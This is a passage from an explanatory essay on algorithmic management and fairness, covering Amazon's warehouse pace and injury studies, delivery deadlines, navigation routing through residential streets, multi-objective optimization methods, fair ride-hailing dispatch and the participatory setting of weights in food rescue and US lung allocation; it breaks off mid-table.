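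Chen and colleagues estimated that drivers' gains from Uber, above the lowest pay they would accept, were more than twice what they would be under a less flexible arrangement. They also estimated that drivers required to work fixed hours at the same pay would cut their hours by more than two-thirds. Uber supplied the data and could review how the paper presented confidential information, but the paper acknowledges that working for Uber may have other drawbacks.

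Later evidence supports this. Context.ph's *Flexibility fuels platform work as earnings rise, ILO study* (2026) describes a survey of 400 Philippine riders and drivers on nine platforms, commissioned by the International Labor Organization. Flexibility was their strongest reason for doing the work, and their average earnings were above the minimum wage. Some of them made deliveries, so the results aren't only about driving passengers.

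Flexible hours don't require separate prices, however. British drivers could already choose their hours when Uber took a fixed commission, so that freedom can't justify the change in how Uber sets their pay. Flexibility is a better argument for leaving waiting time unpaid. If a platform had to pay for every logged-in hour, it would have a reason to limit how many drivers could log in, and some would lose the freedom to work when they liked. This is a practical problem in New York, where pay rules take waiting time into account.

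How much drivers value flexibility also affects how much a platform has to pay them. Ipsos (2026), in research that Uber commissioned, cites Chen and colleagues' estimate that typical drivers value choosing their own hours at about $150 a week. If their only alternative is a job with fixed hours, a platform could pay them up to about $150 a week less than that job does before they would be better off leaving.

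## Who bears the cost of speed in warehouses, deliveries and routing?

Amazon pays its warehouse workers by the hour, so unlike Uber, it bears the cost of their idle time. That gives it a reason to keep them busy, and its software tracks how fast each of them works. In warehouses with robots, a *picker* stands at a station and takes the items customers have ordered out of tall containers that the robots bring. Amazon ranks pickers and packers by the number of items they handle and automatically sends disciplinary notices to the slowest 5%. Repeated notices can lead to dismissal.

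Amazon says its expectations are reasonable because they are based on what the team at each site actually achieves. But a team may achieve its speed by skipping precautions. Workers told Senate investigators that they didn't use ladders properly or wait for help with heavy items, because doing so would have made them too slow. If enough workers do this, the risky pace becomes the normal one, and those who follow the safety rules rank near the bottom.

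### Amazon's studies of pace and injuries

*The “Injury-Productivity Trade-off”* (2024) describes what Amazon learned from its own research. The majority staff of the Senate HELP Committee wrote it after an 18-month investigation led by Senator Bernie Sanders. Amazon gave them only 285 documents, so the account is incomplete.

The largest study, Project Soteria, began in 2020, after injuries unexpectedly fell 40% below their 2019 level in the first months of the pandemic. During those months, Amazon had stopped disciplining people for being slow and had temporarily allowed unlimited unpaid time off. Amazon's analysts examined 42 possible causes, using 28 weeks of data on about 423,000 employees, and concluded that both changes had reduced injuries. In some warehouses, a worker's risk of injury doubled after a first notice for slowness, an increase the analysts attributed to stress and fear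 of being fired. They also estimated that each extra 15 hours of flexible time off made a reported injury 15% less likely.

The Soteria team asked Amazon to keep the pause on discipline and to test more generous time off. Senior leaders refused both requests and asked for proposals that would reduce injuries "without negatively impacting rate/productivity" or on-time delivery. When Amazon resumed discipline in October 2020, it lowered the threshold from the slowest 5% of workers to the slowest 3%, as the team had suggested, but it later returned to 5%.

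Soteria's own objective changed as well. The team had started out looking for ways to minimize injuries. By August 2020 it was working on a different problem, which amounts to

maximize *r* subject to *I*(*r*, *x*) ≤ *I*₀,

where *r* is the number of items a worker handles per hour, *x* stands for policies such as staffing and time off, *I* is the likelihood of injury and *I*₀ is a ceiling on it. Injuries had moved from the objective function into a hard constraint. With the ceiling at the existing level of injuries, nothing in the problem favored reducing them. The team calculated that pickers could go from 282 items an hour to 341 without more injuries, but only if Amazon increased unpaid time off by more than 600%, filled every post and issued far more disciplinary notices. The committee saw no evidence that Amazon adopted this plan.

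One later idea from Soteria might have helped both workers and Amazon. From April to June 2021, pickers at a warehouse in Washington State spent at least a quarter of each shift on a different job. Musculoskeletal disorders, which are injuries to muscles, nerves and tendons, fell by half. The average picking rate dropped from 300 items an hour to 260, then rose above its starting level. The trial covered one site for three months, so chance may explain some of the improvement. Amazon has said publicly that it uses some form of job rotation, but the committee found no evidence that this scheme became permanent.

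In 2022 Soteria proposed a pause of 10 to 15 seconds before each new container reached a picker. Amazon had a second internal team, Core AI, check the analysis. Core AI found that faster workers had fewer injuries than slower ones and suggested that some people were more prone to injury, a trait it called "frailty". It recommended against testing the pause, and Amazon didn't go ahead.

Core AI's comparison can't show what would happen if the same people worked more slowly. One worker told the committee that he used to pick 212 items an hour but managed only 55 after injuring his shoulder. Core AI's data didn't follow individuals over time, so someone like him would appear in it as a slow worker with a high risk of injury, even if working fast had caused the damage. Core AI acknowledged this problem. It also lacked data on the speeds workers were expected to reach. A member of Core AI testified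 that Soteria had failed to control for other possible causes, which is a serious concern for a study of the early pandemic, when so much else was changing. A trial of the pause would have been a better test than either analysis.

### A limit on repetitions

A separate study, Project Elderwand, estimated that the risk of back injury becomes too high at 1,940 picks in a ten-hour shift, or about 216 for each of the nine hours worked. Pickers averaged 2,398, and at some sites they could exceed 3,000 a day. Elderwand proposed that the software stop sending work to anyone going too fast and show a message telling them to take a break.

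The project estimated that the limit would reduce the risk of musculoskeletal disorders by 19.1%. Picks would fall by the same percentage, so the estimate seems to assume that injuries fall in proportion. But Elderwand also found that each additional 100 items per shift raised injury risk by 0.7% to 0.9%. At that rate, removing 458 picks would lower the risk by only about 3% to 4%. The case for the limit was therefore weaker than the 19.1% estimate suggests, though even a 3% reduction would prevent many injuries at a company of Amazon's size.

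Amazon ran a small preliminary trial to measure how much a limit on repetitions would disrupt its operations, with too few people to detect any effect on injuries. It then abandoned the limit. Amazon says the trial showed that the intervention was ineffective, but according to testimony its lawyers cited to the committee, technical problems kept the software from enforcing the limit. That is a reason to fix the software or lower the expected rate, but it doesn't show that fewer repetitions would fail to protect people's backs.

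Amazon has changed its software for workers' benefit in other ways. Its algorithms now direct people to pick and store items between shoulder and mid-thigh height, which Amazon says has improved the cumulative forces on the lower back by an average of 5%. The change doesn't require anyone to work more slowly, whereas Elderwand's limit would have cut the average picker's output by almost a fifth.

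### Amazon's defense and its injury rates

Amazon calls Soteria flawed and says it never used the project's paper. It also argues that if speed caused injuries, injuries would have risen as deliveries became faster. But its US rate of recordable injuries (those needing more than basic first aid) fell by 28% between 2019 and 2023, and its rate of injuries causing lost working time fell by 75%. Amazon attributes its faster deliveries to keeping products closer to customers. That could plausibly shorten delivery times without making warehouse workers pick faster, so delivery times are weak evidence about whether picking faster injures people.

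Amazon's stronger evidence comes from a court case. Washington State had cited the company for unsafe work practices, including one for willfully exposing workers to ergonomic hazards. After six weeks of testimony, some of it about Soteria's flaws, a judge threw out the citations and found that the state had not proved that the pace of work was hazardous. Amazon says the decision was upheld on appeal.

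Amazon's injury rate peaked at 8.7 per 100 workers in 2019 and fell in 2024 for the third year in a row, according to The Star's *Amazon claims warehouses are getting safer. Critics say progress is too slow* (2025). Amazon had promised to halve its rate by 2025. In *Failure to Deliver* (2025), the Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of labor unions, calculates from Amazon's filings that the 2024 rate was still more than 80% above that goal. Serious injuries were nearly twice as common at Amazon as in other companies' warehouses, and 38% of Amazon's US workers were at sites where the injury rate had risen since 2023. Some of the overall decline may reflect a wider trend, since injuries and illnesses across American private industry fell in 2025 for the third consecutive year, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Private industry nonfatal workplace injuries and illness down in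 2025*.

### Laws on work quotas

California's warehouse quota law, AB 701, took effect in January 2022. It covers employers with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across several. They must give each worker a written description of every quota and any penalty for missing it. A quota is illegal if it prevents people from taking meal or rest breaks, using the bathroom or following safety rules.

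The law implies a maximum speed without stating one. Suppose a shift has nine hours of working time and a picker needs 20 minutes for the bathroom, including the walk. That leaves 31,200 seconds. If a safe pick takes 15 seconds, a quota above 2,080 picks is illegal, but if a safe pick takes 12 seconds, the limit is 2,600. An inspector therefore has to know how long a safe pick takes, which a record of actual picks won't show if pickers are already hurrying.

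The California Labor Commissioner's Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report* describes the first year of enforcement of the state's warehouse quota law. The office asked 1,105 employers for their quotas, and 361 replied. Inspectors then visited 654 employers and issued 550 requests for documents. The office received 168 reports of violations, of which 93 alleged that quotas kept workers from following safety standards and 87 alleged that quotas kept them from using the bathroom. The office didn't yet have data on quotas at the warehouses with high injury rates, so the report can't show whether the law made anyone safer.

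In June 2024 the commissioner fined Amazon $5,901,700 for failing to give workers written quotas at two warehouses. The fine was $100 for each violation, according to 404 Media's *California Fines Amazon $6 Million for 59,017 Separate Warehouse Violations*. Amazon's profit in 2023 was $36.9 billion, and at that rate it earned the amount of the fine in less than an hour and a half. The human resources association SHRM reported that Amazon appealed.

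The dispute was partly about whether comparing workers with one another amounts to a quota. The commissioner said Amazon's peer-to-peer evaluations were exactly what the law was meant to prevent. Amazon says employees can check their own performance at any time. But if the standard depends on how everyone else does, workers who know only their own speed can't tell whether they are fast enough. Mindy Acevedo, an attorney who helped workers report their concerns, asked in an interview with the San Francisco broadcaster KQED what missing notices implied about compliance with the rest of the law.

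New York passed a similar quota law in 2022 and a second law, aimed at reducing warehouse injuries, in 2024. Workers at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse in New York City with about 6,000 employees, say Amazon sidestepped the first and ignored the second. The Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026) announced a formal request for an investigation in October 2026, and the state opened one into JFK8 in early November. The Open Society Foundations' *How Union Members Organized to Hold Amazon Accountable* presents the investigation as a success for the workers' union, whose campaign the foundations support. The investigation shows that the state takes the complaints seriously, but the state has not yet established that Amazon broke either law.

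### Deadlines that learn from hurried riders

Food-delivery platforms can automatically turn hurrying into the standard. A platform predicts how long a delivery will take, shows the customer that time and penalizes the rider for missing it. If the platform trains its predictions on recent deliveries, the predictions reflect how long deliveries take when riders are trying to avoid a penalty.

Suppose a trip takes 30 minutes for a rider who obeys every traffic rule, and the platform sets the deadline at 30. Riders aim to finish 10% early in case the restaurant is slow or an elevator is full. Their recorded time of 27 minutes becomes the next deadline. If they keep the same margin, the deadline falls to about 24 minutes, then 22. Riders who won't run red lights may be late so often that they quit, and their slower trips then disappear from the data. The deadline stops falling only when riders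 can't go any faster, or when so many orders arrive late that the platform has to relax it.

In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described this process in an article about riders for Meituan and Ele.me, the country's two largest food-delivery platforms. The maximum time allowed for a three-kilometer delivery had fallen from an hour in 2016 to 45 minutes in 2017 and 38 in 2018. Better dispatching could explain some of the reduction, but riders described speeding, running red lights and riding against traffic to keep up. The article also reported that the apps' directions sometimes sent them the wrong way down one-way streets.

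The platforms responded within days. Ele.me added a button that let customers offer to wait another five or ten minutes, which many readers saw as making customers responsible for a problem the company had created. Meituan promised riders eight minutes of flexibility, but neither measure by itself changed how the system learned.

In July 2021, seven Chinese government and labor bodies told platforms to assess riders by a middle value rather than the "strictest algorithm", and to relax delivery deadlines. If five riders complete the same trip in 18, 20, 24, 28 and 30 minutes, the strictest standard is 18 minutes and the middle one is 24. This helps the slower riders immediately, but if all five start hurrying to beat 24 minutes, the middle value falls and the standard tightens again.

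Meituan published a description of its method two months later. It calculates four delivery times, one with a predictive model and three as safeguards, based on the distance, the city and the separate stages of the delivery. It shows the customer the longest of the four and uses that as the deadline. The safeguards can stop deadlines from shrinking, as long as Meituan doesn't keep recalculating them from the same hurried trips. In 2025 the company also said that by the end of the year it would stop deducting pay for late deliveries. This weakens the incentive to hurry, although a rider may still worry about bad ratings or getting fewer orders.

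### Crashes and ten-minute delivery

Shanghai's traffic police counted 325 crashes involving food-delivery and parcel couriers in the first half of 2019. The crashes killed five people and injured 324. These totals don't separate riders from pedestrians, and without the distance ridden they can't show whether couriers crash more often than other road users. They also don't show how many crashes happened because of a deadline.

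In a British survey, Nicola Christie and Heather Ward of University College London questioned about 200 people who drove or rode for gig-work companies. Nearly half agreed that time pressure could make them exceed the speed limit, and 30% said they had run red lights when short of time. One in ten had been in a collision in which someone was injured, usually themselves. The respondents chose to take part, so these shares may not be typical, but they suggest that when riders hurry, they are the ones most often hurt. As with ride-hailing, pedestrians have even less influence on the platform than riders do.

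Blinkit, Zepto and Swiggy Instamart built grocery businesses in India around a promise of delivery in about ten minutes. Delivery workers who went on strike at the end of December 2025 demanded an end to that promise. Deepinder Goyal, the founder of Blinkit's parent company, replied that the speed came from many small warehouses close to customers. He said workers packed an order in about two and a half minutes, and the rider then covered less than two kilometers in about eight minutes, an average of 15 kilometers an hour. He also said that riders didn't see the customer's countdown.

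This resembles Amazon's defense and could be correct, since short trips allow quick deliveries without fast riding. But an average of 15 kilometers an hour includes time spent at red lights and on stairs, so a rider could reach it by riding at a safe speed throughout or by speeding between stops. Data on top speeds and on crashes per kilometer would help show which is happening.

In January 2026, after India's labor minister met the companies, Blinkit dropped the ten-minute promise from its branding. This may make customers more patient and reduce complaints about riders. But a company can stop advertising a ten-minute target and still keep it in its software, where it affects how many orders riders get and how the company judges them. China's guidance addressed those internal standards, so it could change riders' work more directly, though compliance would be harder for outsiders to check.

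### Shortcuts through residential streets

Amazon had studies of its workers' injuries, and a delivery platform at least has records of its riders' trips. A navigation app collects data from drivers, so it can measure the minutes they save by leaving a crowded highway, but not how often their cars wake a baby or block a driveway.

Suppose the app gives each driver the fastest route, and 2,000 cars an hour are heading for a bridge. If *h* of them take the highway, the trip takes 10 + *h*/100 minutes. If *m* of them take the residential streets beside it, that trip takes 20 + *m*/25 minutes. When everyone stays on the highway, the trip takes 30 minutes, so the first driver to cut through the town saves almost ten. The app keeps sending cars into the town until both routes take 28 minutes, which happens when 200 cars use the residential streets. Compared with everyone staying on the highway,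 this saves the drivers 4,000 minutes in total.

Now suppose the residents together lose 20 minutes for each passing car, counting delays to their own trips and the noise converted into minutes. They then lose 4,000 minutes to the 200 cars, as much as the drivers gain. If the app counted both groups, it would send only 100 cars through the town.

If the app minimized total driving time for all drivers, the town would be worse off. The app would send 300 cars through the residential streets, because each car that leaves the highway speeds up all those still on it. Drivers would save 4,500 minutes, but residents would lose 6,000.

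Researchers simulated the effect of slowing traffic on the streets of Leonia, New Jersey, but the town closed streets instead. In January 2018 it barred drivers without local business from about 60 streets at rush hour, with fines of $200. Waze, the navigation company, had known about complaints like Leonia's for years. Its policy was to change its maps when a road's legal status changed, so a closure could act as a hard constraint on the app's routes even though the app still optimized for the driver's travel time.

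That August, a state judge struck down the restrictions because New Jersey's transportation department hadn't approved them. Even a lawful closure would have protected only Leonia. Some of the cars would probably have cut through neighboring towns, whose residents have no say in Leonia's decisions, just as Leonia's residents have no say in Waze's.

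## What can multi-objective optimization change?

In the bridge example, a navigation app that counted residents' losses as well as drivers' time would send half as many cars through the town. It would add the two together, which is one of several ways to handle two aims. *Multi-objective optimization* is the branch of mathematics that deals with decisions scored on several aims.

Suppose a firm has three possible plans and scores each by its own cost and by the harm to outsiders, both in thousands of euros:

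| Plan | Cost to the firm | Harm to outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 6 |
| C | 10 | 0 |

All three are on the Pareto frontier, because switching from any one to another makes either the firm or the outsiders worse off. A fourth plan that cost the firm 7 and did 8 of harm would not be on it, since B is better for both. An optimizer can discard that plan without anyone deciding how much outsiders matter, but someone has to decide that to choose among A, B and C.

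### Four ways to choose a plan

The most common method is the weighted sum from the held-flight example, with *f* for the firm's cost and *E* for the harm to outsiders:

minimize *f*(x) + *w*E(x).

Plan A then scores 10*w*, B scores 6 + 6*w* and C scores 10. B beats A only if *w* is above 1.5, and beats C only if *w* is below 0.67, so the optimizer never picks B. It picks A when *w* is below 1 and C when *w* is above 1. This happens because going from A to B costs the firm 1.5 for each unit of harm it prevents, while going from B to C costs only 0.67, so any weight high enough to justify the first step also justifies the second.

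The second method puts a cap on harm:

minimize *f*(x) subject to *E*(x) ≤ ε.

Mathematicians call this the epsilon-constraint method, after the Greek letter for the cap. A cap of 6 rules out A, and B is cheaper for the firm than C, so the optimizer picks B.

The third method is *lexicographic order*, the strict ranking that the Yamanashi hospital's software uses for its soft constraints. The optimizer picks C if harm is ranked first, whatever the cost, and A if the firm's cost is ranked first.

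The last method uses a *welfare function*, which scores how well off each party is and usually gives extra importance to those who have least. Let *u*ᵢ be the benefit to party *i*, measured here as the amount by which its loss falls short of 10. Plan A then gives the firm 10 and the outsiders 0, B gives each side 4, and C gives the firm 0 and the outsiders 10. Three welfare functions are common:

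- *Maximin* maximizes the smallest *u*ᵢ. It picks B, where the worse-off side gets 4 instead of 0.
- *Proportional fairness* maximizes Σ log *u*ᵢ, which is the same as maximizing the product of the benefits. It also picks B, with a product of 16 against 0. Under this rule, a change is worthwhile if one side gains by a larger percentage than the other loses.
- *Alpha-fairness* maximizes Σ *u*ᵢ^(1−α)/(1−α), where a higher α favors the worse-off more strongly. At α = 0 it simply adds up the benefits, at α = 1 it becomes proportional fairness (with the logarithm replacing the formula), and as α grows it approaches maximin. In this example it picks B once α exceeds about 0.24.

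The option a welfare function favors can depend on the baseline from which benefits are measured. If the firm measured each side's benefit from a loss of 20 instead of 10, A would give 20 and 10, for a product of 200, while B would give 14 and 14, for a product of 196. Proportional fairness would then favor A over B, although no one's costs had changed.

### Bargaining over weights

Suppose a residents' group persuades the firm to raise the weight on harm from 0.2 to 0.9. The firm still uses plan A, so the residents are no better off despite what looks like a large concession. If the group pushes for a weight of 1.1, the firm's cost jumps from 0 to 10. A firm that would have accepted plan B at a cost of 6 may refuse a cost of 10, and both sides may conclude that no compromise exists.

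They could find one by negotiating over a cap, or by asking for a list of the plans on the frontier. A cap is also easier to discuss because it is in the units of the harm, such as cars per hour or nights at an airport. But caps can cause jumps too. Tightening this one from 6 to 5 would force the firm from B to C. The residents might ask for a small weight on harm in addition to the cap, so that the optimizer picks the less harmful of two permitted plans that cost nearly the same.

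Plans like B arise when decisions are all-or-nothing, such as whether a flight waits or a nurse works on Saturday. If the firm can mix its plans, the problem may disappear. If it used A and C on alternate days, its cost and the harm it does would each average 5, which is better than B for both sides. This could suit residents who live beside the same road all year, but it would do little for a passenger who flew once, on a day when the airline used plan A.

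### The price of fairness

Choosing a fair plan can reduce the total benefit, and *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) works out how large the reduction can be. One of its examples is the U.S. Federal Aviation Administration, which decides which flights wait when bad weather reduces the number that can fly. Researchers had proposed schedules that would minimize the total cost of delay to airlines, but most were never used, apparently because some airlines would have lost out.

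The *price of fairness* is the share of the total benefit that a fair solution gives up:

(largest possible total − total under the fair solution) / largest possible total.

For *n* parties, the paper proves that this is at most 1 − (2√*n* − 1)/*n* under proportional fairness and at most 1 − 4*n*/(*n* + 1)² under maximin. The formulas give these limits:

| Number of parties | Proportional fairness | Maximin |
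|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6% | 11.1% |
| 5 | 30.6% | 44.4% |
| 100 | 81% | 96% |

Cao, Ding and Granot (2023) later showed in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness* that the true limit for two parties under proportional fairness is 6.7%. All these figures are worst cases, and the actual loss may be zero. With thousands of drivers, though, the limits are so high that they rule out almost no loss.

The results also rest on assumptions, including that the set of achievable benefits is *convex*, meaning that any mixture of two possible outcomes is also possible. The three plans don't satisfy this. A and C each give a total benefit of 10 and B gives 8, so the price of choosing B is 20%, well above the two-party limit. If the firm can alternate between A and C, each side gets an average of 5 and the price falls to zero. Bertsimas and colleagues show that without convexity, the price can come arbitrarily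 close to 100% even for two parties.

The limits in the table also assume that every party has the same maximum benefit. Suppose a firm would gain 100 from having all of a resource and residents would gain 10, with each side's benefit proportional to its share. Both fairness rules would split the resource equally, for a total benefit of 55 instead of 100, a loss of 45%. Cao and colleagues find that the worst-case loss is highest when one party could gain a lot and all the others very little, which may well be true of a large firm and the people living near it.

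The price of fairness compares a fair plan with the plan that is best for everybody in total, not with what the firm does now, so it is the wrong figure for a firm to cite as the cost of treating outsiders better. In the held-flight example, the fairer choice also had the lower total cost. The firm can also lose a lot when the price of fairness is low, as in the move from A to B, which cuts its own benefit from 10 to 4.

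### Sharing trips among drivers

Ride-hailing has become a common test case for these methods. Sühr, Biega and colleagues (2019), in *Two-Sided Fairness for Repeated Matchings in Two-Sided Markets*, used a month of data from a taxi app in a large Asian city, with 1,462 drivers and 231,268 trips. The app sent each passenger the nearest available driver. Supply far exceeded demand, and half the drivers earned only 28% of the income.

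The researchers aimed for fairness over weeks, so a driver who did badly on Monday could catch up by Friday. *Temporal Fairness in Decision Making Problems* (Torres, Zehtabi and colleagues, 2024) shows why the period matters, using an example in which one lecturer has taught 8.5 courses over four semesters and another has taught 3.5. Splitting the next three courses equally looks fair for that semester but leaves the gap at five courses, while giving all three to the second lecturer reduces it to two.

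Sühr and colleagues replayed the month of taxi trips under different rules. One let the driver who had earned least choose a passenger first. The others minimized a weighted sum,

λ × (inequality among drivers) + (1 − λ) × (inequality among passengers),

where the passengers' term depended on how far away their drivers were. The researchers measured drivers' income as the length of their paid trips minus the unpaid drive to each pickup. Compared with sending the nearest driver, the results were:

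| Rule | Drivers' total income | Total distance to pickups | Inequality in total income | Inequality in income per active hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest earner chooses first | −41% | +190% | −99.6% | −21% |
| Weighted sum for total income, λ = 0.5 | +1.0% | −4.3% | −2.5% | −4.7% |
| Weighted sum for total income, λ = 1 | +0.3% | −1.3% | −13% | −6.6% |
| Weighted sum for hourly income, λ = 1 | −2.7% | +13% | +135% | +444% |

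Letting the lowest-earning driver choose first made total incomes almost equal, but mainly by making drivers poorer. They drove much farther to reach passengers, and passengers waited longer. The rule was also unfair to drivers who worked long hours, because it pushed everyone toward the same total income.

Two of the weighted sums seem to benefit everyone. However, the researchers attribute the passengers' gains to chance, because the new matches happened to leave drivers closer to later passengers, and they don't expect this in general. The study is therefore weaker evidence for gains without trade-offs than the airline experiments in which counting missed connections saved money.

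The last rule was supposed to equalize hourly income but made it less equal. It compared every driver with the highest hourly income any driver had reached, even if that driver had since gone offline. One more trip raises a new driver's hourly average much more than it raises the average of someone who has worked for weeks, so the optimizer kept giving trips to newcomers, and those who had worked longest got almost nothing. The researchers suggest comparing drivers only with others who are currently available. An operator that adopted the original formula without testing it could have sincerely claimed that its software was designed for equal pay.

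These results come from a simulation that assumes every trip takes the same time and nobody refuses a trip. The software was also too slow for practical use. In *Ride-share matching algorithms generate income inequality*, Bokányi and Hannák (2019) used a simulated city to study the same conflict between equal incomes and total revenue.

### Newer dispatch experiments

In *HCRide*, Jiang, Yang and Wang (2025) trained a system to minimize a weighted sum of passengers' waiting time and the unfairness of those waits, with a cap on how often it sends drivers to areas they avoid. They tested it on 1.07 million trips by 1,200 vehicles in Shenzhen and 214,000 trips by 800 vehicles in New York. They compared it with a baseline that minimized waiting time in each round of matching without looking ahead.

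In Shenzhen, average waits fell by 5.5%, and unfairness in waiting times fell by 13% between areas and 17% within them. The share of trips to areas that drivers avoid fell from 18.2% to about 14.7%, just under the cap of 15%. The improvements in New York were slightly larger. Some of the gain came from planning ahead, which the baseline couldn't do. Waits in Shenzhen were only 1.8% shorter than under the strongest earlier method, which used the same measure of fairness, and unfairness between areas was about 5% lower.

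The system's definition of a fair wait is debatable. It sets a longer fair wait where there are more passengers for each driver who likes to work there. This reflects how hard an area is to serve, but it can also make long waits count as fair in neighborhoods that drivers avoid. The system infers drivers' preferences from where they have worked, which may partly reflect where the platform sent them. The results do not include drivers' pay.

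*RideSkill* (2026) varied the strength of a fairness rule in simulations with 800 to 1,200 vehicles. When the software left idle cars where they were, a stronger rule reduced differences between vehicles with little loss of overall performance. The rule had less effect when the software also moved idle cars to busy areas, because those cars had typically earned the least. A platform might therefore reduce inequality just by helping idle drivers find work, which is also in its own interest.

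In *LLM-ODDR*, Lyu, Feng and colleagues (2025) had a language model dispatch taxis using data from Manhattan, balancing the platform's revenue against fairness in drivers' incomes. The model can explain its decisions in words, but it needs more computing power than conventional methods. The researchers also note that language models have trouble weighing aims measured in different units. *Fair Policy Optimization in Major-Minor Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2026) tested pricing and dispatch together in a simulator based on New York taxi records.

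All these experiments used simulations or replayed past trips. Neither Sühr and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues report that any platform adopted their method. Without a real trial, it is hard to know whether drivers would refuse the trips a fairer system offered them, or whether passengers would switch to a competitor if they had to wait longer.

### When the harm is wrong

Better formulas can reveal choices an operator didn't know it had. *FairVizARD* (Kumar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) replays the same day's taxi requests under two dispatch systems side by side. A user can see which neighborhoods each system leaves without a ride and how evenly it shares trips among drivers. The tool doesn't determine which system is fairer, since passengers' and drivers' interests often conflict.

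But every method works with the numbers it gets. Suppose the firm with three plans measures only half of the harm it does, so that A appears to cause 5 and B to cause 3:

| Method | Choice with the true harm | Choice with half the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *w* = 1.2 | C | A |
| Cap of 6 | B | A |
| Lexicographic order, harm first | C | C |
| Maximin | B | A |
| Proportional fairness | B | A |

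Four of the five methods now choose Plan A, which does the most harm. Plan A's measured harm is within the cap, although its true harm is 10. The method that puts harm first still works because halving the harm figures doesn't change their order, but if the firm measured no harm at all, it would choose Plan A too.

Dispatch research has similar gaps. *A General Incentives-Based Framework for Fairness in Multi-agent Resource Allocation* (2025) measures fairness to drivers by how evenly the software shares out trips. Ten short trips therefore count the same as ten long ones, though they may pay much less. *Unequal Trips, Unequal Places* (2026) points out that research on fair dispatch measures how systems assign vehicles, but not the unequal delays that arise later when vehicles compete for road space. A formula can also share trips evenly among drivers without accounting for the people whose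 streets they use.

Nokhiz and colleagues trace such omissions to ignorance, error and a preference for short-term goals. Better methods can correct some errors, and a list of plans makes ignorance less likely if someone has measured the harm. But a firm that prefers short-term profit can see all three plans and still choose A. *Trading the System Efficiency for the Income Equality of Drivers in Rideshare* (2020) leaves this choice to a "policy designer", who sets how fair and how profitable the system should be. Jiang and colleagues say operators could change HCRide's 15% cap to suit their goals. If a platform set it at 19%, the baseline's 18.2% would already comply, and the cap would not require the software to send drivers to fewer of the places they avoid.

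## Who could set the weights, and how?

The people affected, a public body, or elected officials with expert advisers could choose these caps and weights instead of the operator. A food charity, the American organ transplant network and Boston's schools have each tried one of these approaches.

### A food charity's vote

412 Food Rescue, a charity in Pittsburgh, collects surplus food from grocery stores and other donors. A dispatcher picks a shelter, food pantry or similar organization for each donation, and a volunteer drives it there. On busy days, each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place and often chose whichever recipient was convenient. As a result, 20% of the recipient organizations got 70% of the donations. The charity wanted software to help, but first it had to decide how much farther volunteers should drive to reach people in greater need.

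Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019), in *WeBuildAI*, asked the people involved. Three of the charity's staff, eight people from recipient organizations, six volunteers and six donors took part. Each began by looking at 40 to 50 pairs of imaginary recipients and choosing which should get a donation. The recipients differed in eight factors, including travel time, the local poverty rate and the number of weeks since their last donation. From these choices, a program estimated a personal set of weights β for the formula

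score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₈x₈,

where each *x* is a recipient's value on one factor.

Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rule. They then compared the two models on 50 new pairs and picked the one that represented them better. Ten chose the estimated weights and five chose their own rule.

For each new donation, every participant's model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the software combines the rankings with the *Borda rule*, which gives *m* − *k* points to the option ranked *k*th out of *m*. Suppose one model ranks a pantry first, a shelter second and an after-school program third, while another ranks the shelter first, the program second and the pantry third. In total, the shelter gets three points, the pantry two and the program one. A dispatcher sees the 12 highest-scoring recipients and makes the final choice.

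Someone still had to decide how much each group's vote counted. All but one of the participants thought this should depend on people's roles. On average, they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipient organizations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Three staff members shared the 46% and eight recipients shared the 24%, so each staff member had about five times the influence of someone from a recipient organization.

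Lee and colleagues tested the software by replaying 1,760 donations from 2018:

| | Dispatchers | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality in donations (0 = equal, 100 = one recipient gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Share going to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' neighborhoods | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance driven | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

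The software did better on both fairness and distance, so the dispatchers' choices were not on the Pareto frontier. But the study doesn't show how much the vote contributed. Software with weights chosen by the staff alone might have done about as well, because a dispatcher can hardly compare 380 organizations for every donation. The replay also assumed that volunteers would make the new trips.

Participation did correct one of the staff's assumptions. They had expected volunteers to care most about short drives, but some gave recipients' needs just as much weight. One staff member suggested that the charity had mostly heard from people who complained.

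The people who ate the food had no vote. The charity had no contact details for them, and they generally didn't know how the food reached them, so employees of the recipient organizations spoke for them. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests using the same voting rule to govern AI systems built from components that different people contribute, possibly giving more influence to those who contribute more. That would leave out anyone who bears the costs but contributes nothing.

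### The American lung score

When a donor's lungs become available in the United States, software ranks the patients who could receive them. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets the national rules, used to sort patients into 36 classes, partly by distance. A patient 249 nautical miles from the donor could rank ahead of a much sicker one at 251. In March 2023 the network replaced the classes with a single score out of 100. *Establish Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Miller and Alcorn, 2021) set out the score in full before the network's board voted on it.

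The score is Σ *W* × *R*, where *W* is the weight of a factor and *R* is the patient's rating on it, from 0 to 100%. A patient with a rating of 75.6% for urgency, which has a weight of 25, gets 18.9 points for it. The network has since changed the weights once:

| Factor | Weight in 2023 | Weight since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (how soon the patient is likely to die without a transplant) | 25 | 23.6 |
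| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Under 18 | 20 | 18.9 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.7 |
| Antibodies that rule out many donors | 5 | 4.7 |
| Height | 5 | 4.7 |
| Has previously donated an organ | 5 | 4.7 |
| Distance from the donor | 10 | 15 |

A committee of the network chose the original weights using several kinds of evidence. An analysis of the old rules found that, for lungs from adult donors, they had in effect given distance a weight of 81% and medical priority only 10%. The committee also invited patients, professionals and the public to judge which factor in each of several pairs mattered more. The 196 people who responded gave priority to children, to survival before and after a transplant, and to patients who are hard to match. Most ranked efficiency low, except those connected with the organizations that recover organs. The old policy had therefore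 put most of its weight on something most respondents ranked low, much as the Belgian head nurses' rosters differed from the weights they had stated.

The committee did not simply adopt the survey's weights. It used simulations to see what different weights would do:

| Weights | Deaths while waiting | Median distance (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Old rules | 435 | 195 |
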